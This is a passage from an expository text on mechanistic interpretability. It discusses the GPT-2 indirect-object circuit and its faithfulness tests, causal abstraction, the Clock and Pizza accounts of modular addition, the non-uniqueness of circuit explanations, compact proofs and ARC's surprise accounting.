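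The position seems to come from the duplicate token and induction heads, as the proposed mechanism requires. Patching the S-inhibition heads reduced the difference. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads with a wrong position had at least 88 per cent of that effect, while patching them with other names in the same positions had less than 8 per cent.

The induction heads also show that a part may not always do the same job. Other researchers had discovered such heads through a different behaviour, in which a model that has read "A B" predicts "B" when it later reads "A" again. In this circuit, their output mainly indicates where a name appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

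### Faithful, complete and minimal

When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the difference between the logits fell by only 5 per cent. The eight backup heads, most of which had contributed little before, had taken over. The team guessed that this self-repair resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues had to check that nothing else was missing from the circuit, and they set three tests. The first, faithfulness, compares the whole model, M, with C, the same model with every head outside the circuit replaced by its average activation. If F is the average difference between the two logits, the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, or 13 per cent of F(M), which was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

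Faithfulness can't detect spare parts. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and gets the right answer if either one works. An explanation that includes only one of them would be perfectly faithful, although it leaves out half of the mechanism. The second test, completeness, therefore damages the circuit and the model in the same way. For every set K of parts in the circuit, this gap should be small:

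|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example with two circuits, let K be the one that the explanation includes. Removing K leaves the explanation with nothing, so it fails, while the model still works.

There are too many possible sets to try them all. Sets picked at random, and sets made up of a whole class of heads, gave small gaps. But a search that added heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's normal score. These sets mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no obvious meaning. So the circuit is not complete by the researchers' own standard, and they said it fails the most challenging tests.

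Minimality, the third test, checks that the circuit has no useless parts. For each head, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing the head and K together gives the circuit a different score from removing K alone. Every head passed, but for some the difference was only about 1 per cent of the normal score.

The comparison with a smaller circuit makes me distrust faithfulness as a test on its own. The smaller circuit left out half of the full circuit's 26 heads: the backup heads, the negative name movers and the weaker heads in two other classes. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so someone who looked only at this score would have chosen the less complete explanation.

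The circuit also contains only attention heads. The researchers left the model's ordinary units running throughout these tests, and when they removed all of those after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore achieved the 87 per cent with the help of many units that nobody has explained.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake, which is a harder test of an explanation than reproducing known behaviour. If the model works by avoiding repeated names, then repeating the right name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about Mary between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, which suggests that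 adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The researchers admitted that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing about the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads reading from the second "Mary", which their account did not cover.

### Eighty-seven per cent by which method?

According to Miller and colleagues, this is the most studied circuit in any language model. They measured its faithfulness again and found that the result depends heavily on the method of ablation. They list six choices a researcher has to make, including the size of the parts to ablate, the replacement value, and whether to ablate at every position in the text or only at some. The seven earlier studies they compared each made a different combination of these choices.

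Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they replaced activations with ones from another sentence instead of with averages, and when they ablated at every position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

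The circuit's score also depends on how we average across sentences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. If we average the differences first, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.5, or 80 per cent. If we first work out a percentage for each sentence, we get 50 and 200, which average 125 per cent. The original study used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for its circuit.

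The scores for single sentences varied widely too, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The score is a percentage of the model's own difference, so it becomes very large when that difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. This seriously limits the circuit's use in explaining a single output.

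They then looked at tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from short programs, so the right answer was known. One of these outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". A connection from its input to its attention head carries information about the position of each letter, which the program needs and which is the same for every text. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. It seems not to belong if its value is instead replaced with one from another text, because that changes nothing. Both results are correct, and which one we want depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

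I don't think this refutes the account of how GPT-2 small finds the name, because the experiments on what the S-inhibition heads pass on do not depend on the 87 per cent figure. But it means that a faithfulness score is nearly meaningless without a description of the method, just as an explanation is without an exact statement of what it explains. In the original study, using averages left in place the information that a name should come next, so the circuit explains which name the model predicts, given that it will predict one.

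*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task, partly because success is easy to score, and reported that GPT-2 small got 79.7 per cent of its sentences right. This is far below 99.3 per cent, probably because the paper used a stricter test than checking which of two names scores higher.

Because the circuit is well known, an AI system may be able to recite much of it, and finding it again would then be weak evidence that the system can analyse a network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and names its main classes of heads. The answer wrongly attributes the discovery to Anthropic, although the team came from Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also says the S-inhibition heads suppress the score of the repeated name, when they mainly redirect the name movers.

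Hu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which the algorithms that circuits implement stayed fairly consistent during training and across models of different sizes, even when different heads carried them out. But they warn in 2026 that results from patching vary with the method, and the field has not agreed on a standard test.

### Matching interventions

A score like 87 per cent compares a model with part of itself. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) instead compare a network with an algorithm that people can understand. Roughly, they count the algorithm as a faithful simplification of the network if matching interventions on the two give matching results. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), Geiger and an earlier team were the first to apply this idea to AI models.

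The condition in symbols is:

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network, such as setting an activation to 5. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm is ω(i), and τ translates the network's state into a state of the algorithm. The equation has to hold for every intervention in some chosen set. If the set includes doing nothing, the network and the algorithm must also agree on ordinary inputs.

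ARC's network is small enough to check by hand. The proposed algorithm stores the first number as D, and then outputs x1 − D and D − x1, where x1 is the second number. The proposed translation is that D is the first unit minus the second. To test it, we can use what Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, which is patching done on both sides:

1. Run both on (−2, 9). The network's units hold (0, 2) after the first number, and the algorithm's D is −2.
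2. Run both on (3, 1), but after the first number replace the network's units with (0, 2) and the algorithm's D with −2.
3. The network turns (0, 2) into (2, −2), adds (1, −1) to get (3, −3), sets the negative number to zero, and outputs (3, −3).
4. The algorithm outputs 1 − (−2) = 3 and −2 − 1 = −3.

The results match, and the algebra we did earlier for this network guarantees that they match for every other pair of inputs.

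Now suppose someone claims that the first unit alone stores D. We replace only that unit, which changes (3, 0) to (0, 0), and the network outputs (1, −1). The algorithm still predicts (3, −3), so the claim is false. Ordinary runs could not have shown this, because both claims use the same algorithm, which always gives the right outputs. If we had tested only positive numbers, the false claim would have passed, since the second unit is then always zero after the first number.

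D is spread over two units here, and the helices that language models use for addition are spread over many more. Earlier versions of the theory could not handle quantities that share activations. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover them, and showed that ablation, patching, steering and several other methods are special cases of it.

Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers who study them look for an approximate match in practice. One measure is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. The three-step algorithm for finding Mary shows why a partial match can be informative. It tracks only which name is repeated. When the S-inhibition heads passed on a wrong position, the difference between the logits went from 3.55 to −0.99, and when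 they passed on a wrong name as well, it fell to −3.16. If the heads passed on only which name is repeated, the wrong position alone would have either completely reversed the model's preference or had no effect. The algorithm therefore needs two variables, one for the name and one for its position.

How convincing a match is depends on the translation τ, because researchers have proved that the condition is trivial to meet if τ can be arbitrarily complicated.

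### A table of right and wrong answers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the model. More exactly, for inputs from a given distribution, the activations that the explanation predicts at each layer should be close to the model's actual ones.

If we copy all of GPT-J's answers to Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 sums into a lookup table, mistakes included, the table matches the model's behaviour on those sums perfectly. But the table has no steps between question and answer, so we can't use it to predict what will happen when a researcher replaces the helix for 36 with the helix for 46. The helix account is less accurate about the answers but much more faithful to how the model produces them.

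A table can be a good explanation of some networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may have memorised some answers. If GPT-J had stored each sum separately, a table would be a fair description of what it does, and an account with helices would be unfaithful, however elegant.

Matching activations isn't quite enough, however, because a much bigger table listing every activation for each of the 10,000 sums would also match the model at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude such a table by requiring an explanation to be shorter than the data it covers and to match the model's causal structure at each stage. The table is too long to meet the first requirement, and it fails the second because it doesn't show what changing an activation would do. This second requirement is essentially the one that causal abstraction makes precise.

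In May 2026 Ayonrinde and another group proposed a graded version. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, doubt that layers are the right units for comparison, since some circuits extend over several layers. They divide the model into components of any kind and ask whether someone could rebuild each component from its explanation alone. If f is a component and f* is the rebuilt version, the requirement for every component is:

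d(f, f*) ≤ ε

Here d measures how much the two differ, and ε is the tolerance. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is true, but nobody could rebuild it from that, so the description fails. Researchers can measure d on ordinary text only, or also on runs in which they have intervened, which is a stricter test. (The same paper measures the length of explanations in bits.)

Gauderis and colleagues say that this kind of faithfulness includes the other two, because anyone who can rebuild all the components can put them together and recover the whole model's behaviour. This is right if the rebuilt components are exact, but if they are approximate, small errors can compound. If twenty components in a row each make a number 5 per cent too large, the result will be more than two and a half times its correct value. Anyone who sets a tolerance for each component therefore also has to check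 the behaviour of the whole rebuilt model.

The proposal is theoretical, but researchers have met something like its standard at least once, when Olah's team rebuilt the curve detector by hand. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not do the same for the layers of GPT-J that add the two helices. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, a fair test would be to replace them with three hand-built heads that only copy the name they read from, then check whether the model still predicts "Mary" as the person who gets the drink.

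## Can one behaviour have several correct explanations?

Tests of a proposed mechanism can rule out some explanations of a behaviour and still leave more than one, in two situations that are easy to confuse. Two networks may do the same task by different methods, so each needs its own explanation and both can be right. Or several conflicting explanations may pass the same tests on a single network, in which case the tests are not enough to establish how it works. Researchers have reported both situations, mostly in networks small enough to search thoroughly.

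### Five plus nine on a clock

Much of this work uses modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at some limit, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 5 + 9 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it did well only on the pairs it had trained on. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

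Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by rotation. With 12 numbers on a circle, each step is 30 degrees, and the method works like this for 5 + 9:

1. Put 5 at 150° and 9 at 270°, and store each angle as a cosine and a sine. This gives (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1).
2. Add the angles by multiplying these numbers. The new cosine is (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, and the new sine is (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60°.
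3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(60° − 30° × c). The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8 scores −1.

The right answer, 2, scores only 0.13 higher than the next best answers. Adding a second circle, on which each step is 150 degrees, widens the gap to 1. On that circle, 1 and 3 score −0.87, which brings their totals to zero. The answer 2 now totals 2, and the next highest, 0 and 4, each total 1. The trained network used five circles.

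Removing any one of the five made the network's errors much worse, but removing everything else from its output scores reduced its error measure by 70 per cent. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 ordinary units with formulas made of sines and cosines, which raised the error by only 3 per cent. This is stronger evidence than anyone has for the same calculation in GPT-J. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the ordinary units compute the values the method needs.

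### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two versions of such a transformer to add modulo 59. One had normal attention and seemed to use the rotation method, which they called the Clock. The other had constant attention, which gave every position the same weight. It learned to add just as well, but by a method they called the Pizza.

The Pizza also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, halfway from the centre to the rim. Other pairs that add up to 2 modulo 12, such as 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 3 + 11 and 6 + 8, have midpoints on the same straight line, which runs from 1 through the centre to 7. Each possible answer has its own line, and together the lines divide the face into slices.

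A network can find the right slice using only absolute values, which ordinary units can compute because |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x). One method uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. For example, the midpoint of 5 and 9 is (−0.43, −0.25), so the first coordinate of the result is 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives a second coordinate of 0.35. The point (0.18, 0.35) lies at about 63 degrees, and the nearest hour is 2, at 60 degrees. The trained networks used a version with more terms.

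The Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, so the midpoint can't determine whether the answer is 4 or 2. No two of 59 equally spaced points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the network gives the right answer a low score for those pairs. Using several circles helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

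Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. They measured "distance irrelevance", which is near 1 if the score for the right answer doesn't depend on how far apart the two inputs are, and near 0 if it depends almost entirely on that distance. They also shifted each input's position on the circle slightly and compared the effects on the output. Shifting either input has the same effect in the Pizza, because it uses only the sum of the two positions. The Clock multiplies the positions, so the effect of shifting one depends on where the other is.

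| Test | Constant attention (Pizza) | Normal attention (Clock) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the two nudges | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

They then trained networks whose attention was a mix of the two, M′ = αM + (1 − α)J, where M is the normal attention pattern, J is the constant one and α is between 0 and 1. The networks learned the Pizza when α was below some threshold and the Clock when it was above. The threshold was higher in wider networks. The researchers' explanation is that attention can multiply two inputs together, which the Clock needs, while wider layers of ordinary units make the Pizza easier to learn.

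Most of the networks didn't fit either description neatly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 per cent of the four-layer ones arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between repeating a result and reaching the same conclusion in a different set-up. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other prime numbers, other amounts of data and more layers. But if Zhong and colleagues are right, the conclusion that such networks add by rotation still depended on the kind of attention used.

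### The dispute about the Clock

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two methods are much closer than this, because both are versions of one strategy that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. To find 5 + 9 modulo 12 with this theorem, we work out the remainders when the answer is divided by 3 and by 4. Both remainders are 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2, so the answer is 2.

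The number 59 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to divide by, but a circle can do something similar. Each unit responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the groups from several circles have only the right answer in common. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order but keep their notes in different formats. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza share one general algorithm but may be two different circuits for carrying it out.

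In the group's next paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own networks and examined the numbers going into the ordinary units. If the Clock network had already added the angles, these numbers should have formed a circle. Instead they formed a filled disc in both networks, as midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of their variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

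I don't think this settles the matter, because the disc shows how the calculation starts, while distance irrelevance is measured on the final scores. The midpoint of two inputs identifies the answer unless the inputs are exactly opposite, so later units could start from the disc and still produce scores that hardly depend on distance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990 in its own networks, which add modulo 31, so by that measure they are clearly Clocks. The paper also warns against relying on how well a formula fits, because the Clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variation in artificial Pizza scores, and the Pizza formula explains the same share of the variation in artificial Clock scores.

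Getting every sum right is even weaker evidence of which method a network uses. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes three idealised networks built from different combinations of cosine and square waves, and proves that all three approach perfect accuracy at modular addition as they get wider.

### What stays the same between runs

Two networks with the same design also differ if they start from different random weights. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) compared 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks, including remembering a value during a delay and tracking a position. It measured how much the networks differed in their weights, in how their activations changed over time, and in how they behaved on sequences twice as long as those in training.

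Harder tasks made the activations and behaviour more alike across training runs but the weights more different. An account of how activations develop may therefore apply to another run when an account of particular weights would not. When the researchers made training reshape the networks' features more strongly, the activations again became more alike, but behaviour on longer sequences became more varied. Two networks can therefore have similar activations on familiar inputs and still respond differently to new ones.

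Larger networks were more alike in all three respects, which is encouraging if we want one explanation to cover many networks. But a larger network doesn't necessarily have fewer possible explanations.

### One network, 85 circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search through the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers wanted to know whether standard tests would reveal which method the network used.

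They first looked for circuits by removing every possible combination of units and connections in turn and checking whether what remained still computed XOR perfectly. It did in 85 cases. They then tried to read each remaining unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that agreed with the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, and 45,543 in total.

One unit can have two readings. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is the number of inputs that are 1. The unit computes OR if we treat any activation above 0.5 as "yes", and AND if we raise the cut-off to 1.5. Nothing in the unit itself makes either cut-off more correct.

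The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that matched it under interchange interventions. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places that matched an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one place that matched an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but using more than four gates made no clear further difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

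The totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and XOR has only four input combinations, so an explanation has few cases to match. Some of the 85 circuits might also fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used. But these points don't account for the two different algorithms, which both matched the network perfectly under intervention.

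### When the translation does the work

Méloux and colleagues considered only logic gates and fairly simple ways of reading them from activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allows the translation between a network and an algorithm to be as complicated as we like. It proves that, under what it calls mild conditions, any algorithm can then match any network perfectly. One of its assumptions is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.

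That assumption makes the result less mysterious. If a network has only stored 5 and 9, a translation that looks up the stored pair and returns 2 would make it seem that the network had added them, when the translation did the adding. The proof also has to deal with interventions, but the translation can mislead in the same way.

The paper's experiments used two tasks, one of which was the choice between "Mary" and "John". Flexible translations scored almost perfectly even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The translations also worked on new examples, although the proof amounts to a kind of overfitting, which we might expect to fail there. The paper leaves the reason as an open question. Checking a match on new inputs therefore isn't enough to rule out a spurious one.

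### Features depend on the length of the list

A similar choice affects the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, because its training penalises the total amount of the patterns it uses. Suppose the pattern (1, 0) stands for "red", (0, 1) stands for "ball", and a sentence about a red ball produces the activations (1, 1). Reproducing these activations takes an amount of 1 of each pattern, for a total of 2. If the autoencoder has room for a third pattern of the same length, (0.71, 0.71), it can reproduce them with 1.41 of that pattern alone, so the penalty favours a single "red ball" feature.

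Both lists reproduce the activations, so we cannot tell from the activations whether "red ball" is one feature or two. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder can split a broad feature into narrower ones depending on its settings, as Williams and colleagues described. The fraction of a model's features that researchers have found hard to interpret therefore depends partly on the tool, because the total number of features does. The result of the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, however, remains true even if another autoencoder would have divided the activations differently.

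### Allow only simple translations

The most direct response to the matching problem is to restrict the translation, usually to a linear one, which can only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. A linear translation can't look up 5 and 9 in a table of sums. ARC's ten-parameter network satisfies this restriction, since the stored number is one unit's activation minus the other's.

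An explanation that allows only linear translations may miss information that a network stores in a non-linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a clearly non-linear form. According to the paper, no such case was known for a variable with a causal role in a pretrained language model. Neuroscientists often use linear translations between brain activity and computer models, but some think these are too restrictive and others think they allow too much.

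The restriction also doesn't help with the unit that can be read as AND or as OR, because both readings use the same number and a simple cut-off. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear translations only if researchers already have reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they have to weigh how well a translation works against how complicated it is.

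### Prefer the better explanation

Scientists often need other grounds for choosing between theories that fit the same data. In *Evaluating explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such grounds, called "explanatory virtues", from four approaches in the philosophy of science. Roughly, a Bayesian asks how probable an explanation is given the evidence. Thomas Kuhn valued accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The physicist David Deutsch prefers explanations whose details are hard to change without spoiling the explanation, and those who hold nomological accounts look for general laws. The paper recommends compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove something about a network's performance in few steps, but says that researchers still need a clear definition of simplicity.

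How simple a network's method looks depends on how it is described. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every possible frequency, so researchers thought these networks used a messier method than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the description. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from 3⁰, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers in this order, multiplication becomes addition on a circle, and the network's calculation uses only a few frequencies.

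Counting parts is an even less reliable way to choose between explanations. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more unit than another. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation.

A better reason to prefer one explanation over another is that it covers more behaviours. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same circles for sums, months, weekdays and hours. A single account of all four tasks is more informative than four separate ones, and it implies that damaging the circles should affect all four. The paper also warns that calling this "a mechanism" hides its several interacting parts.

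New interventions are the most useful test, because two explanations can make the same predictions about an intact network but different ones about a damaged network. The Clock and the Pizza both predict correct sums from an intact network. If only one circle is left, the Pizza predicts failures for numbers nearly opposite each other and the Clock doesn't. Zhong and colleagues saw one of these results in each of their two networks. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance which intervention will separate two explanations, so the question may stay open for a long time. For the XOR network, the two algorithms had already passed every intervention that the test required.

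### Accept more than one

Two explanations can both be correct if they describe a network at different levels. McCracken and colleagues' remainder strategy and Zhong and colleagues' Pizza could both be true of one network, since the Pizza would be a way of carrying out the strategy. Accepting both only requires being clear about which level a claim refers to. Separating levels doesn't help when two explanations conflict at the same level, for example if a particular unit computes AND according to one and OR according to the other.

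A more radical reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues mention a debate about interventions that may activate pathways a network doesn't normally use. Critics said that explanations based on such interventions misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that they still allow people to predict and control the network. That may satisfy engineers. But anyone who takes this view can no longer say that the network works as the explanation describes, which matters when someone wants to know how it will behave in untested conditions.

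When several explanations pass the tests, we can claim to understand only what they have in common. For modular addition, this is quite a lot. In all the accounts, the network places the numbers on circles and combines several circles to single out the answer, and Nanda and colleagues showed that removing a circle harms the network's performance. Researchers still dispute how the network combines the two numbers' positions. For the XOR network, the explanations that passed the tests may have little in common beyond the four right answers, which were known before anyone looked inside the network.

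## Can the amount of understanding be measured?

A score would help people choose between explanations that pass the same tests, and could also show how much of a network's behaviour the best explanation leaves out. In the main proposals, the behaviour to be explained is the network's accuracy, which is the share of inputs from a stated distribution that it gets right.

### Proving that a network is accurate

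Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. A computer can prove a network's accuracy by running the network on all 64^4 possible inputs (about 16.8 million). This takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the network. The researchers chose four numbers because this brute-force method was not feasible for more.

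Working out what the networks do made it possible to shorten the proof. Each network has one attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it reads to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 5, 12, 30 and 31, then 31 gets about 77 per cent of the weight, 30 gets nearly all the rest, and the network outputs 31.

A compact proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken idea about the mechanism can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Because the argument is short, the amount of computation needed to run the program is a fair measure of the proof's length.

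Gross and colleagues first used how the head combines its inputs. They proved that a network must be right about an input if it is right about certain simpler inputs, each containing at most three different numbers. Checking only those simpler inputs reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million. They then used the fact that the head gives more weight to larger numbers, which let them group all the numbers well below the largest and check only the worst case in each group.

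| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |

The last column shows how many separate numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the structure the proof relies on is real. When the proof consists of running every input, the count is 64 output scores for each input, or about a billion numbers in total.

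Proofs that use more of the mechanism are shorter, but they guarantee less. Understanding has to be judged by how much a proof of a given length guarantees, not by length alone, since proving that a network is at least 0 per cent accurate takes no work. How much such a proof guarantees seems to depend on how faithful the explanation is. In some proofs, Gross and colleagues replaced the head's attention with a simpler pattern that depends only on the size of each number. This pattern fitted some of the 151 networks better than others, and proofs of the same kind guaranteed higher accuracy for the networks it fitted better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat compact proofs as a way to score explanations that researchers have found by other means.

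The guarantees weaken because we have to assume the worst about whatever a proof simplifies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's score when the last number is even and nothing when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. Together they always add 10. Checking the parts separately is faster, but each has a minimum of 0, so we can guarantee only a total of 0, even though that would require the same last number to be both odd and even. We can partly fix this by working out the second part's average contribution for each last number and adding it to the first part's contribution before finding the minimum. Without this step, the 70.2 per cent in the table drops to 34.9 per cent.

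Such losses also compound. The head's attention comes from multiplying several tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, the worst possible combination of small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting proof guaranteed practically nothing. Random errors mostly cancel. A hundred errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, and almost never to 100. But a proof can't rely on this without a reason why these particular errors cancel, and the researchers suspect that there is often no short reason.

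The researchers also found one step they couldn't shorten. They knew that the head copies numbers but did not fully know how its weights do so, so they had to multiply out the tables for that step in full. This supports the idea that a proof's length reflects what people don't understand. However, all the evidence comes from one toy task, and the proofs did not teach the researchers anything very new about it.

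### Counting coincidences

ARC, which funded this work, doubts that anyone will ever prove such guarantees for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), a proof has to account for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, and it is very hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is a sensible estimate because nobody has found a pattern that favours one digit over another.

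ARC wants explanations of networks to work in the same way. What it calls a heuristic explanation starts from the assumption that things are unrelated, and is revised when someone points out a connection. ARC produced one for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. By estimating the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst, ARC came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs did, although the estimate might be wrong.

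To score heuristic explanations, ARC uses surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, so one fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10. The surprise of an explanation counts the coincidences it relies on, or the things somebody checked that could have turned out otherwise. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation. Assuming the behaviour therefore gains nothing, because it adds as much to the explanation's surprise as it removes from the remaining surprise.

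ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. In the top half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines those into a single output. The bottom half has the same layout and takes the same inputs, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Every gate is either AND or OR, and any wire may have a NOT on it, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

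With no explanation at all, each of the 2^8 = 256 inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

One can easily observe that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. The total is about 107.25 bits.

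Next, the NOTs follow a pattern. For each of the eight wires where inputs enter a half, either that wire or its counterpart in the other half has a NOT, but not both. On the seven wires further along, the two halves match. Describing this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation, one for each pair of wires. Because of the pattern, corresponding wires tend to carry opposite values, with a correlation of −1 at the inputs. If we assume the ANDs and ORs are random, the correlation halves at each layer and is −0.125 at the final gate. That gate outputs FALSE only if both halves are FALSE. The probability of this would be 0.25 if the halves were unrelated, and the correlation reduces it by 0.125 × 0.25, to 0.21875. The probability of TRUE is therefore 0.78125, and 256 × log2(1/0.78125) is about 91.17 bits. With 16 bits for the explanation, the total is 107.17.

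Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "x AND y" is false exactly when "NOT x OR NOT y" is true, so swapping the gates and negating the inputs makes the bottom half the negation of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, so an OR of them is too, which leaves nothing to explain.

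| What the explanation includes | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR and the NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
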